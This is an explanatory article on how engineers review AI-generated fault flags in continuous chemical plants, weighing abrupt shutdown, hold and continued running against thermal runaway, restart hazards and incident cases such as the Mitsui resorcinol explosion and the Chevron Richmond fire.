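# Human review of AI-flagged faults in continuous chemical plants when an abrupt shutdown is itself dangerous

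## How a fault flag reaches a person in a continuous plant

A continuous chemical plant often runs for months or years between planned stops. Its reactor stays full and hot while feed enters at one end and product leaves at the other, unlike a batch reactor, which the crew fills and empties for each reaction. When a pump, valve, compressor or heat exchanger begins to fail, the equipment around it is usually still running.

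Some owners now use software that searches plant measurements for early signs of such failures. The software produces AI flags, which are reports by a statistical or learned model that equipment is failing or the process is behaving abnormally, made before any measurement has reached a protective limit. In its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes linked interest in these tools to ageing plants and a shortage of safety staff. It also quoted a plant owner who would trust AI only with non-critical equipment, but who added that such equipment may not need inspecting at all.

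### Layers of protection

Engineers protect a process in layers. The first is regulatory control, which runs continuously without anyone's attention. A sensor measures a temperature, for example, and a controller compares it with the desired value and moves a valve to reduce the difference. If the temperature drifts anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator responds. The next layer is the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves separate from normal control. When a measurement crosses a set limit, this system trips the plant, meaning it automatically stops equipment or a whole unit. The last layer consists of relief devices, such as spring-loaded valves and bursting discs, which the pressure of the process forces open.

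HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives rough failure rates for some of these layers in its guidance on control systems. A designer may not claim that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of running. HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, and allows one in a hundred only where the site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. International standards grade automatic safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A function at SIL 1, the lowest, fails between one in ten and one in a hundred of the times it is needed.

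Suppose the control system fails once in eleven years, the operator misses one failure in ten, and the trip misses one in ten of those the operator missed. If the layers fail independently, a failure gets past all three about once in 1,100 years. But a single broken sensor that serves the controller, the alarm and the trip can defeat all three, and the estimate then falls back towards eleven years. HSE therefore expects trips to be sufficiently independent of the control system, including in their power supplies and cable routes.

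### Stopping, and waiting

A trip is supposed to bring the process to a safe state, which IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, defines as the state in which safety is achieved. For some equipment, this only requires closing a valve or cutting the power. HSE points out that other equipment needs continuing action, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that halts the reaction. The safe state then depends on a continued supply of electricity, compressed air or water.

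An abrupt shutdown, triggered by a trip or an emergency button, takes seconds or minutes and skips the normal sequence of steps. In an orderly shutdown, the crew cools, empties or depressurises the plant in planned steps, which can take many hours. Both can leave the plant in the same final condition, but it passes through very different conditions on the way, and an abrupt shutdown can itself cause an accident.

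The plant can also be held instead of fully stopped, idling or running at a reduced rate while someone checks or repairs the fault. An article by engineering contractors, *How safe are emergency shutdowns in real life?*, describes an automatic version for a unit that cracks heavy oil at more than 400 °C and 120 bar. Their "cutback" system lowers the feed temperature, brings in an alternative feed or gas, or reduces the pressure in a controlled way, depending on what has gone wrong. The operator can then correct the upset and return to normal running. If the temperature still keeps rising, the emergency shutdown overrides the cutback.

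Early warning affects the choice among these options. An unexpected shutdown is expensive to recover from even when nobody is hurt. The Liaison Council argues that detecting trouble early improves both safety and output because the crew can stop the plant "via a normal procedure".

### Alarm, trip and AI flag

Plant engineers use "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines it as an audible or visible means of indicating a malfunction or abnormal condition to the operator. The alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 add that the condition must require a timely response. The consultancy exida's *Alarm Management* concludes from the definition that a message meant for an engineer, a maintenance technician or a manager is not an alarm. HSE adds that matters that do not deserve the operator's attention should go into a log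 instead.

By this definition, most flags about worn equipment are not alarms, because they go to an engineer and seldom need an answer within minutes. A flag about the behaviour of the process, sent straight to the control room, is closer to an alarm but usually lacks a fixed response. HSE's guidance calls for a safety-related alarm to have a written procedure that is simple, obvious and invariable, but the right response to a worn pump bearing depends on whether there is a spare pump.

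| | What sets it off | Who receives it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Usually one measurement crossing a fixed limit | Control-room operator | A timely response, preferably one written down in advance |
| Trip | A measurement crossing a protective limit | The operator sees it, but nobody has to act | An automatic stop of equipment or a unit |
| AI flag | A pattern across many measurements, each of which may be within its limits | Reliability engineer or control-room operator | A check, then a human decision |

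An alarm often comes before a trip. The alarm system can draw on both the ordinary control system and the safety instrumented system, according to the standards body ISA, so a rising temperature may first set off an alarm and then, at a higher limit, trip the unit. Ideally, the AI flags the fault before the alarm sounds.

Flags fall into two kinds. The first concerns the condition of equipment, such as a vibrating bearing, a heat exchanger fouled with deposits, or a sticking valve. The Liaison Council describes a plant owner whose vibration sensors used to reveal trouble in an agitator, the device that stirs a tank, several weeks before it failed. A model trained on the same kind of data detected a change months before failure. It had learned how the vibrations of the bearings and the reduction gear normally vary together, and it measured how far new readings departed from that pattern.

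The measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account. For two readings *a* and *b*, each expressed in standard deviations from its usual value, with a correlation *r* between them, the distance *D* follows from

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose that *r* is 0.9. If both readings are 1.5 standard deviations high, *D* is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If one is 1.5 standard deviations high and the other is 1.5 low, *D* is about 6.7, which is very unusual. Neither reading would trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations, so a model that uses *D* can flag a machine even when every gauge looks normal.

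Fouling and sticking suit a slightly different calculation, in which a model predicts one sensor's reading from all the others. A heat exchanger whose outlet runs steadily warmer than predicted is probably collecting deposits. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes a system of this type built by the engineering firm Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil. The system combines vibration and valve positions with pressures, temperatures and flows, and covers both instrument faults and process upsets.

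The second kind of flag concerns the process as a whole and leaves less time. The Liaison Council has in mind abnormalities that will become apparent in anywhere from 20 or 30 minutes to a few days. Plants rarely go wrong, so the model has few examples of faults to learn from. Developers therefore usually train it only on normal operation and have it flag anything that departs from that. They then test it partly on simulated faults.

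Engineers can also train a model on simulated faults so that it names the likely cause. Amblard, Groll and colleagues did this for a process that turns ethylene into ethylene oxide in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026). One learned rule indicates a leak ahead of the compressor when the temperature of the gas entering the heat exchanger has changed but the measured flow has not. The readings came from the first seconds after each fault. A diagnosis that fast is useful to an operator, but if the danger develops equally fast, there is no time for human review.

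### The path of one flag

In a hypothetical plant, a reactor continuously runs an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction, and a pump drives cooling water around the vessel. The standby pump is out for repair for three more days. This morning a model flagged the running pump for bearing wear. The water is flowing normally, the reactor temperature is steady and no alarm has sounded. The crew could close the feed valve, but the vessel would still hold hot, reacting liquid that needs cooling water from the pump.

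The flag begins with vibration readings from sensors on the pump's bearing housings and readings of motor current, water flow and pressure from other instruments. The model compares the latest readings with a record of the pump working normally and produces a score.

A score becomes a flag only when it passes a threshold that someone has chosen. If the threshold is too high, the warning comes late or never, and if it is too low, people waste time checking healthy machines. The Liaison Council's example for process anomalies puts missing as few real signs as possible first, followed by keeping false alerts below an agreed frequency so that checking them doesn't take up too much of the operators' time. It also requires the alert to come early enough for someone to act on it.

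Triage comes next. A flag about a bearing normally goes to a reliability engineer, a specialist in how equipment fails, who looks at the trend over past weeks and asks about harmless explanations such as a loose sensor, a change in the pump's load, or recent maintenance. A process anomaly would go to the control-room operator, who compares it with the measurements operators have always watched. In the Chiyoda and Seibu Oil system, the output also indicates which part of the process is affected, and the operator either changes how the plant is running or has the suspect device checked and repaired.

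For the cooling pump, the engineer sends a technician, who takes a vibration reading with a handheld instrument, measures the bearing temperature, listens to the pump, and perhaps draws a sample of the lubricant. The most direct evidence is the most useful. HSE recommends measuring the flow of cooling water rather than only checking whether the pump has stopped, since a pump can turn without delivering water. The field check may show that the pump is sound, confirm the wear, or be inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, how much weight to give the flag is a hard question of probability.

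Someone then decides what to do, though who that should be is disputed. Whatever the decision, the crew records the flag, the findings, the action and the reasons. This record can also be used to test the model. For software that judges corrosion from photographs of pipes, the Liaison Council recommends comparing its output with what inspectors later find, and examining the model if the two disagree too often. A model that was accurate when new may become less accurate. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in several countries, lists the drift of process models over time among the main risks of using AI in such settings.

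### Where review stands in relation to the trip

None of these steps involves the safety instrumented system. In the Liaison Council's scheme, the interlocks have their own inputs and connection to the plant, and they act regardless of the model's output. The Council also bars learned models from any safety function rated SIL 2 or higher. HSE's older guidance describes expert systems as normally supporting operators, and treats their use for direct control as novel and requiring its own risk assessment.

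This separation is still necessary when a person reviews the model's output. If a wrong output could lead to a death, the Liaison Council requires a full assessment of the safety systems, even if the model only supplies background information and a person makes every decision. The owner can assume a lower severity if there are independent interlocks and the owner can show that they are reliable.

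The trip takes precedence over human review and does not wait for it. Suppose the hypothetical plant has a trip on low cooling-water flow, and the bearing seizes while the engineer is still on the telephone. The trip closes the feed valve at once, without anybody's permission. The crew may not switch off the trip to gain time for discussion; CISA lists bypassing safety processes as another risk that comes with AI. The time available for review is the time left before the process reaches the trip limit, minus the time the crew needs to notice the flag and carry out its decision. If the bearing is wearing slowly, that may be days, though nobody in the control room can be sure.

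The people holding the flag have four possible answers:

- **Stop:** they shut the reactor down in an orderly way while the pump still works, because they no longer trust the cooling on which its safety depends.
- **Continue under assessment:** they run for the three days under a documented assessment, with extra checks on the bearing and a stated point at which they will stop.
- **Hold:** they reduce the feed and let the reactor settle at a lower rate, where it produces less heat, until the standby pump returns.
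- **Let software act:** they allow an automatic system to make the first move, such as cutting the feed as vibration rises, within limits that engineers fixed beforehand.

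## Why an abrupt shutdown can cause the accident

In the hypothetical plant with the worn cooling pump, pressing the emergency button would stop the feed but leave the reactor full of hot, reacting liquid. The steel around it would also still be hot, and any unit that relied on the reactor for steam or product would lose that supply without warning. The stored heat and reactive material can take hours to disappear. During that time the plant is in a condition its crew rarely sees, and afterwards the crew has to restart it.

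### Heat in a reacting liquid

The temperature of a reacting liquid depends on how fast the reaction generates heat and how fast the cooling removes it. If *T* is the absolute temperature of the liquid and *C* is the heat needed to warm all of it by one degree, then

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *G* exp(−*B*/*T*) − *K*(*T* − *T*c).

The first term on the right is the heat generated, which grows roughly exponentially as the liquid warms. *G* depends on how much reactive material the vessel holds, and *B* on how sensitive the reaction is to temperature. The second term is the heat removed, which grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the liquid and the coolant, which is at *T*c. *K* is the heat removed per degree of difference, and it depends on the area of the cooling surface and how fast the liquid moves across it.

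Mitsui Chemicals' *Resorcinol Plant Accident Investigation Committee Report* (2013), on a 2012 explosion in Japan, gives a *B* of about 17,800 kelvin for the peroxide mixture in the reactor. At 96 °C, one degree of warming makes such a liquid generate about 14% more heat. If the coolant is 30 degrees colder than the liquid, the same warming increases heat removal by only about 3%. The control system has to keep making up the difference by sending more water or colder water.

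If the cooling pump stops, *K* falls almost to zero throughout the vessel. If the stirring stops, *K* falls sharply only for the liquid far from the cooling surface, so a thermometer beside the cooling coil can show a falling temperature while the rest of the liquid heats up. Closing the feed valve cuts off fresh reactant, but in many continuous reactors the feed is colder than the contents, so closing the valve also removes that cooling. Whether the temperature then stabilizes depends on how much unreacted material is left in the vessel. A liquid that can decompose by itself can keep generating heat without any feed.

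Without any cooling, the liquid heats itself faster and faster. The time to runaway is approximately *T*²/(*B* × *r*), where *r* is the present rate of warming. *T*²/*B* is the rise in temperature that makes the reaction about 2.7 times faster, which is 7.6 degrees for the Mitsui mixture at 96 °C. The entire runaway takes only about as long as those 7.6 degrees would take at the starting rate, because each further degree takes less time than the last. The estimate assumes that no heat escapes and that the reactant doesn't run out. Combined with the investigators' formula for the warming rate in degrees per minute, ln *r* = 45.808 − 17,831/*T*, it gives these times:

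| Temperature of the liquid | Rate of self-heating | Time to runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0.009 degrees a minute | About 12½ hours |
| 96 °C | 0.08 degrees a minute | About 1½ hours |
| 104 °C | 0.23 degrees a minute | About 35 minutes |
| 120 °C | 1.6 degrees a minute | Between 5 and 6 minutes |

Between 96 and 104 °C, the people deciding what to do lose nearly an hour.

### The Mitsui Chemicals explosion

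The reactor that exploded made a peroxide, which later steps turned into resorcinol, an ingredient of tyre adhesives. It ran in batches of about 40 hours, each of which went to an intermediate tank that fed the later, continuous steps. The heat balance is the same in batch and continuous plants, although a batch changes over time, and this one was close to its highest peroxide concentration. Air bubbling up through the vessel supplied oxygen and stirred the contents. The cooling coils occupied only the lower part of the vessel.

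At 23:20 on 21 April 2012, the site's utilities plant failed and the steam supply stopped. The crew activated the emergency shutdown at 23:32. An interlock, the logic that carries out the protective steps, cut off the air and switched the coils to emergency cooling water. It also sent in nitrogen, which kept the vessel's contents outside the explosive range and the liquid moving. The water pressure was low at first, so the operator asked the utilities plant to raise it. The temperature peaked at 97.7 °C at 23:56, and the shutdown had slowly brought it down to 96.1 °C by 0:40.

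The operator wanted faster cooling and, from his experience with finished batches, expected the normal circulating water to cool faster. At 0:40 he released the interlock to switch back to that water, without following the prescribed procedure. This also stopped the nitrogen, which he didn't notice. The main screen did not display the nitrogen flow, and no alarm covered its loss. The shutdown manual gave no temperature below which it was safe to release the interlock.

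From then on, the liquid around the coils kept cooling while the liquid above them heated itself. The committee calculated that the upper liquid was almost still within 15 minutes. Coils at the bottom of a vessel cannot set up natural convection, so the cold liquid stays below and the hot liquid above, according to *Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended*, by Japan's national institute for occupational safety (JNIOSH).

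At 1:33 an alarm indicated 104 °C in the upper liquid. The operator thought the reading came from the gas space and that the liquid was at a normal 96 or 97 °C. He added water from the top. At 1:45 he realised the nitrogen had stopped, and after checking other readings he decided to restart the air compressor, which was running by 2:11. At 2:15 the reactor burst at an estimated ten or more times its design pressure. The explosion killed one person, injured 25 and damaged 999 buildings outside the site.

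The reactor burst 95 minutes after the nitrogen stopped, close to the 93 minutes calculated from the formula, but this match depends partly on the choice of sample. The Mitsui Chemicals committee took its data from liquid it had first given the same heat history as the real batch, and untreated liquid heated at a different rate. JNIOSH's sample contained less peroxide and took about an hour longer to run away. A careful laboratory test before the accident could therefore have badly misled the crew about how long they had.

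The older tests were even more misleading. They used small samples heated quickly, and their results suggested that sudden heating began only at 150 °C or above. When JNIOSH ran such a test, warming the sample by ten degrees a minute, it detected no heat from the reaction below about 110 °C. Self-heating of less than a tenth of a degree a minute is easy to miss at that rate. An instrument that prevents the sample from losing heat detected self-heating from 95 °C, one degree below the reactor's normal temperature.

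The immediate cause of the explosion was the release of the interlock, so the accident is poor evidence that the emergency shutdown was a mistake and better evidence about the hours after a shutdown. The temperature had fallen by 1.6 degrees in 44 minutes. At that rate, the liquid would have taken more than seven hours to reach 80 °C, which the committee later set as the maximum temperature for releasing the interlock. Until then, safety depended on an uninterrupted supply of nitrogen and water. JNIOSH also criticised the nitrogen supply because its flow was less than half that of the air used for stirring in normal operation. It noted that the reactor had cooled slowly in a previous emergency shutdown too. The company's reviews of earlier process changes had not identified the problem.

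### Hot metal, and contents that set

Metal shrinks as it cools, and an abrupt shutdown cools some parts much faster than others. If something prevents a steel bar from shrinking, the stress in the bar is its stiffness times its expansion per degree times the fall in temperature. For ordinary steel, a fall of 100 degrees Celsius produces about 240 megapascals, close to the stress at which common grades begin to deform permanently. Pipes usually have some freedom to move, so the real stress is lower. But a thin tube cools faster than the thick plate that holds it, and the inner surface of a vessel wall may cool faster than the outer one. Slow cooling keeps these temperature differences small, which is one reason an orderly shutdown takes many hours.

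An abrupt shutdown can overheat the tubes in a furnace. Oil or gas flowing through them normally carries heat away from the metal. If a trip cuts the fuel and the flow together, the hot brick lining keeps radiating heat to tubes whose contents have stopped moving. Stagnant oil can also break down into coke, a hard carbon deposit. After the restart, the coke insulates the metal from the oil, so the tube has to run hotter to pass on the same amount of heat. *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008), which drew on a database of 1,000 incidents, lists missing temperature sensors on furnace tubes among the most frequent design faults.

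A transition can also cause equipment that is already damaged to fail. *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) reviewed 100 fires and explosions at refineries, petrochemical plants and similar sites that each cost more than US$50 million. In eight of them, piping or equipment gave way during start-up, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses that had gone unnoticed in steady running. In two cases, flange bolts had worked loose after a serious upset made a relief valve chatter or a pipe vibrate. Jarvis and Goddard don't say how many of the eight failures involved thermal stress rather than, say, corrosion or a bad weld, so the physical argument is stronger here than the evidence from accidents.

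Some materials stay fluid only while hot and moving. Molten plastic sets in a cold pipe, and some liquids polymerise, or link into solid chains, if they stand too long. Blockages in product lines are expensive to the plant, but a blocked vent is dangerous because gas can no longer escape, and a gauge beyond the blockage may show no pressure.

In 2001, a tank at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, became more dangerous after the plant stopped. CSB, the American board that investigates chemical accidents, includes the accident in a digest on start-ups and shutdowns. During an attempted start-up, equipment downstream of the reactor had problems, and the crew put an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a catch tank to get it out of the way. The plastic decomposed and gave off gas, which made it foam into the connecting pipes, where it solidified and plugged the inlet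 of the vent line. About 12 hours after the attempted start-up, workers were opening a cover on the tank when the trapped pressure blew it off, killing three of them.

### Reverse flow through leaking valves

While a plant runs, its pumps and compressors maintain the pressure differences that keep fluids moving in the right direction. After they stop, fluid flows from whichever vessel has the higher pressure. Check valves are meant to prevent reverse flow, but Duguid lists over-reliance on them as a common design fault.

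Manual valves also leak. At First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, steam leaked through manual valves into a distillation column that the crew had shut down five weeks earlier and thought was isolated. The steam heated 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers. CSB advises owners not to rely on a single closed valve. They can close two valves with an open drain between them, fit a solid plate in the line, or disconnect the pipe.

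A leaking valve also contributed to the explosion at Husky's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, on 26 April 2018. The unit was a fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products using hot catalyst powder. The powder circulates between a reactor full of oil vapour and a regenerator, where air burns off the coke. CSB's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* stresses that a shutdown has to keep the air and the vapour apart. The operators had closed the slide valves in both catalyst lines as part of the shutdown procedure, according to CSB's *Factual Investigative Update*.

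One of those valves was severely eroded inside, and the pressure in the regenerator was higher than in the reactor and the equipment beyond it. Air mixed with hydrocarbons, and IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, attributes the ignition to deposits that catch fire on contact with air. Two vessels exploded, and debris punctured an asphalt tank, whose contents later burned. *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (Yersiz, 2023) reports 36 people injured, none killed and $550 million of property damage.

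This shutdown was planned for maintenance, so it isn't direct evidence about abrupt ones, but it does suggest that an orderly shutdown isn't automatically safe. An emergency stop that relied on the same worn valve would have faced the same leak, with less time for anyone to notice the pressures. A valve can pass catalyst for years without trouble and still fail as a barrier when it has to close. Insurance Journal's *‘Ineffective’ Safeguard Cited in Husky Oil Refinery Blast in Wisconsin* (2018) reports that Husky had considered the valve failing while open but not while closed, and that CSB found similar failures behind a 2015 explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California.

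### Upsets in connected units

Neighbouring units often share steam, cooling water and a flare, the burner that disposes of surplus gas. One unit's product may also be the next unit's feed. If the first unit stops abruptly, the second has to slow down or stop too. When several units stop together, they may all send gas to the flare at once.

The Mitsui accident began with an upset of this type. According to JNIOSH, the failure of the utilities plant forced emergency shutdowns at 70% of the plants on the same steam system. The operator of the peroxide reactor then had to telephone the failed utilities plant to ask for more pressure in the emergency cooling water. Mitsui Chemicals later changed the interlock to signal the utilities plant automatically.

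Eight of the 100 losses that Jarvis and Goddard reviewed followed a power failure, a loss of steam or cooling water, or an equipment trip. This count doesn't separate losses caused by the sudden stop from those that the loss of power or cooling would have caused anyway. Even so, before the crew with the worn cooling pump stops their reactor, they need to know what else depends on it and whether the services needed for a safe stop will still be available if several units shut down together.

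### Restart

If a plant stops as a precaution, someone must eventually start it again. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' bulletin *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) gives several reasons why restarting is harder than steady running. Manual valves may be in the wrong position, equipment may be new or modified, and the instructions may be inexact. The crew may be tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to resume production. Continuous plants also start so seldom that people get little practice.

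Most of these problems were present at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, in 2008. The plant was restarting after a long outage in which the company had replaced a pressure vessel and upgraded the control system. A runaway reaction burst the vessel and killed two people. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new controls.

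CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) describes another restart in more detail. On 19 May 2018, a crew in Pasadena, Texas, was starting a reactor after scheduled maintenance. Ethylene vapour condensed and ran into the reactor, where it collected as a cold liquid. When the crew heated the contents in response, some of the ethylene turned back into gas and the pressure rose.

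An interlock should have reduced the pressure automatically, but the operators had disabled it while they investigated a different problem, caused by a hand valve that should have been open. The control room was receiving about 160 alarms an hour. The relief system on this reactor was set to open at 740 pounds per square inch, compared with 1,150 on the plant's three other reactors, and the operators did not remember the difference. They were also limiting gas flow to the flare to stay within an environmental permit. When the relief valve opened, it discharged ethylene through a horizontal pipe towards contractors whose welding probably ignited it. The fire injured 23 workers.

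The start-up explains the rise in pressure but not all of the harm. CSB attributed the accident to the design of the relief piping, which pointed towards an area where people worked. It noted that a cooling or power failure could have opened the same relief valve at almost any time. None of the contractors near the outlet was needed for the start-up, so Kuraray could have prevented the injuries by keeping them away.

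Both of these restarts followed long outages in which people had opened or replaced equipment. A restart a few hours after a false trip, with nothing dismantled, avoids some of that danger. But it may have other hazards, such as half-cooled metal or a reactor full of old material, and the crew has had less time to prepare.

### What the incident statistics can support

Safety guidance often quantifies the danger. The CSB states in its digest that process safety incidents occur "five times more often during startup than during normal operations", and that 50% of incidents in refining happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Both figures come from much older sources.

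CSB took the first from a 1995 handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body. The handbook cited a 1992 publication on large property losses by Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker. The second comes from Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 trade-magazine article by two ExxonMobil engineers. Citing articles Duguid published in 1998, they wrote that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in "transient" operations but has at least half of its incidents then. The consultancy post LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* says the claim is based on 500 incidents. It accepts the claim, though it acknowledges that newer data to check it are not readily available.

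Incident counts measure risk only when divided by the time spent in each condition or by the number of start-ups. CSB does not specify whether "five times more often" means five times as many incidents per hour or five times as many in total. If a plant spends 1% of its time starting up and 99% running normally, an hour of start-up is five times as dangerous as an hour of normal running under the first reading, and 495 times as dangerous under the second.

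The ExxonMobil engineers do give a figure, 10%, for the share of time plants spend in transient operation. If half of the incidents happen in that time, transient operation is nine times as dangerous per hour as the rest. But the share of time can't be worked out from a list of incidents. Duguid's later database, for example, records the mode of operation when each incident happened but not how many hours the plant spent in that mode. The 10% therefore needs its own source, and the article doesn't give one.

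The categories are also broad. The Chemical Processing article includes start-ups, planned shutdowns, unusual feedstocks, emergency actions, reactor runaways and losses of containment in transient operations. An incident that begins in steady running therefore becomes "transient" once the reaction runs away, so part of the 50% follows from the definition. Duguid found that 45% of his 1,000 incidents happened outside normal operation, but he also put maintenance in that class.

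Jarvis and Goddard separate these conditions better than most. Their 100 losses date from 1996 to 2015, and their published counts and percentages work out as follows:

| What was happening at the time | Losses |
|---|---|
| Normal running | 36 |
| Start-up | 19 |
| Maintenance | 17 |
| Switching between tanks, reactors or other equipment | 9 |
| After a utility failure or an equipment trip | 8 |
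| Planned shutdown | 0 |
| Other unusual conditions | 11 |

Nineteen of the losses occurred during start-ups and none during planned shutdowns. This does not prove that planned shutdowns are safe, since the Husky accident three years later would have met the US$50 million threshold. Still, the difference suggests that much of the risk of a precautionary stop comes at the restart. Only two of the study's losses occurred at plants it classed as chemical, compared with 51 at refineries and 28 at petrochemical plants.

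The share of accidents that happen during start-up also varies by source. According to AIChE, three of the 38 major incidents that CSB had investigated since 1998 (8%) happened during the start-up of continuous equipment, but those three killed 22 people. CSB investigates only some accidents, so its sample may be no more typical than an insurer's.

Even with perfect counts, it would be hard to tell whether a shutdown caused an accident, because plants often stop when something is already wrong. If a compressor fails, the unit trips and a fire follows, the trip may have caused the fire or kept it from being worse. Listing that fire under "shutdown" makes stopping look more dangerous than it is. Accident databases have the same effect because they leave out shutdowns that prevented accidents. Of the 36 losses in normal running, 31 were failures of piping, equipment or seals, and an earlier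 stop might have prevented some of them.

A crew with a worn pump needs to know the risk of one complete cycle of shutdown, repair and restart, rather than the hourly rate, so that they can compare it with the risk of running for three more days on a bearing that might fail. If it does fail, the plant may shut down abruptly anyway, in worse conditions.

Measuring that would take records of every stop and restart at many similar units, including the uneventful ones. Each record would need to include the reason for the stop, the faults known beforehand, whether the stop was abrupt or orderly, and whether anyone opened the equipment before the restart. The most useful comparison would be between units that stopped and units that kept running with the same fault. It would need adjusting for severity, because crews are more likely to stop for worse faults.

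If one cycle in 10,000 ends in a serious accident, researchers would need records of about 100,000 cycles to expect ten accidents. They could learn sooner from milder events, such as small leaks and relief valve openings, if the rate of these events rises and falls with the rate of serious accidents. Many owners could probably work out the times of past stops and starts from stored process data, but the reasons for them, and what the crew knew when it decided, are available only if somebody wrote them down.

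## The case for stopping when containment or protection is in doubt

A crew usually has to choose between stopping and continuing without figures for the risk of either. Some accident investigators and regulators think that if hazardous material is escaping, or if the protection against a serious accident is in doubt, the crew should by default start shutting down and look for the cause afterwards. Rafael Moure-Eraso, then chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, took this position after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. In the board's *CSB Releases Technical Report on Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2013), he said that Chevron should have stopped the unit when it first saw the leak and moved its workers to a safe place.

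The argument has three premises. People who don't know the cause of a fault can't know how bad it could get. Investigating the fault takes time and brings more people close to the equipment. And because a running plant earns money, its staff tend to accept reasons for continuing more readily than reasons for stopping.

Simple arithmetic shows why the first premise matters. Let *p* be the chance that the fault causes a serious accident before anyone can repair it, and *q* the chance that a shutdown and restart cause an equally serious one. Stopping is safer if *p* is greater than *q*. If *q* is one in 10,000, a crew needs to be confident that *p* is smaller than that to keep running, and a crew with a dripping pipe of unknown thickness has no grounds for that confidence. If *q* is one in 50, because the process is hard to stop safely, the same reasoning may favour continuing.

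### The leak at Richmond

The Richmond refinery fire is the best-documented example of what supporters of stopping fear. A person found the leak without help from AI, so the fire is evidence about the decision to stop, not about AI flags.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), an operator on a routine round at about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012 noticed a puddle 18 inches (45 cm) across. Oil similar to diesel was dripping from an insulated pipe overhead at about 40 drops a minute. The pipe came from the crude oil distillation column, and the operator saw that there was no way to isolate the pipe. The oil inside was at nearly 340 °C, about the temperature at which it ignites by itself in air.

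The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader judged the leak to be serious but too small to require a shutdown. They called the refinery's fire department, which taped off a 20-foot (6-metre) square around the leak and treated the area outside it as safe. At about 5:00 the shift team leader told the control room to reduce the flow.

Forty people entered the unit before the pipe burst. Fifteen were firefighters and 14 were operations staff. The rest included managers, two inspectors, three scaffold builders and a contractor who fitted clamps over leaks. Some outgoing workers stayed to help after a shift change, which made the crowd larger.

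The inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe but recent measurements showed enough metal to last until 2016. The group therefore suspected local damage that a clamp might cover, perhaps caused by a support rubbing against the pipe. They decided to check by stripping off the insulation while hot oil was still flowing.

Firefighters on the ground first pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole, but gave up when the pipe moved. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it and began to cut away the metal cover. They kept cutting after white vapour appeared. Then oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet away. The hose teams put it out and knocked off more insulation with jets of water. By then oil was spraying from the pipe, and the managers decided to shut down the unit, which takes hours.

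The pipe burst at about 6:30. Hot vapour engulfed 19 employees, including some well outside the tape, and ignited about two minutes later. Eighteen had escaped by then, several by crawling along their hoses. The nineteenth, a firefighter in an engine 65 feet (20 metres) from the leak, got out through the flames in full protective clothing. Six employees suffered minor injuries. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

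The delay put more people within reach of the vapour, and the search for the cause may have damaged the pipe. Metallurgists found a dent that matched the tip of a pike pole. It was at the torn edge, in the area where the rupture probably began. Some firefighters believed the oil was at about 54 °C, and the written hazard assessment recorded the pressure but not the temperature.

### What the inspectors did not know

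The corrosion was sulfidation, in which sulphur compounds in crude oil react with iron and thin hot steel. It thins a large area, so a pipe is more likely to burst than to leak through a pinhole, as Chevron's corrosion manual warned. Carbon steel with less than 0.1% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as steel with more. The refining industry had known since at least 1974 that low-silicon steel was vulnerable.

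The length of pipe that burst contained 0.01% silicon, and the elbow welded to it contained 0.16%. Chevron monitored the line's thickness at 19 points, including one on that elbow but none on the length that burst, so the inspectors' reassurance applied only to the places Chevron had measured. A model trained on the same readings would also have had no data from the length that burst.

An inspector measured the failed length of pipe in 2002 and found that it had lost about a third of its original 8.2 mm wall thickness. The result went into a note in the database, and nobody measured that length again. Even this reading would have suggested there was plenty of time. The pipe dated from 1976, so at its average rate of corrosion it would have taken another 26 years to lose the next third, leaving roughly 2.8 mm, which an industry guide gives as a default minimum. It burst ten years after the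 reading, so either the corrosion had sped up or the reading had missed the thinnest part.

The group at the pipe thus had a plausible explanation supported by data, but it was wrong. Others at Chevron had better information. The company's corrosion specialists had recommended in 2009 that its refineries measure every component of such lines. Ellen Widess, head of Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, said that Chevron's metallurgists and inspectors had recommended action as far back as 2002. Nobody made sure that the incident commander heard from people with that knowledge.

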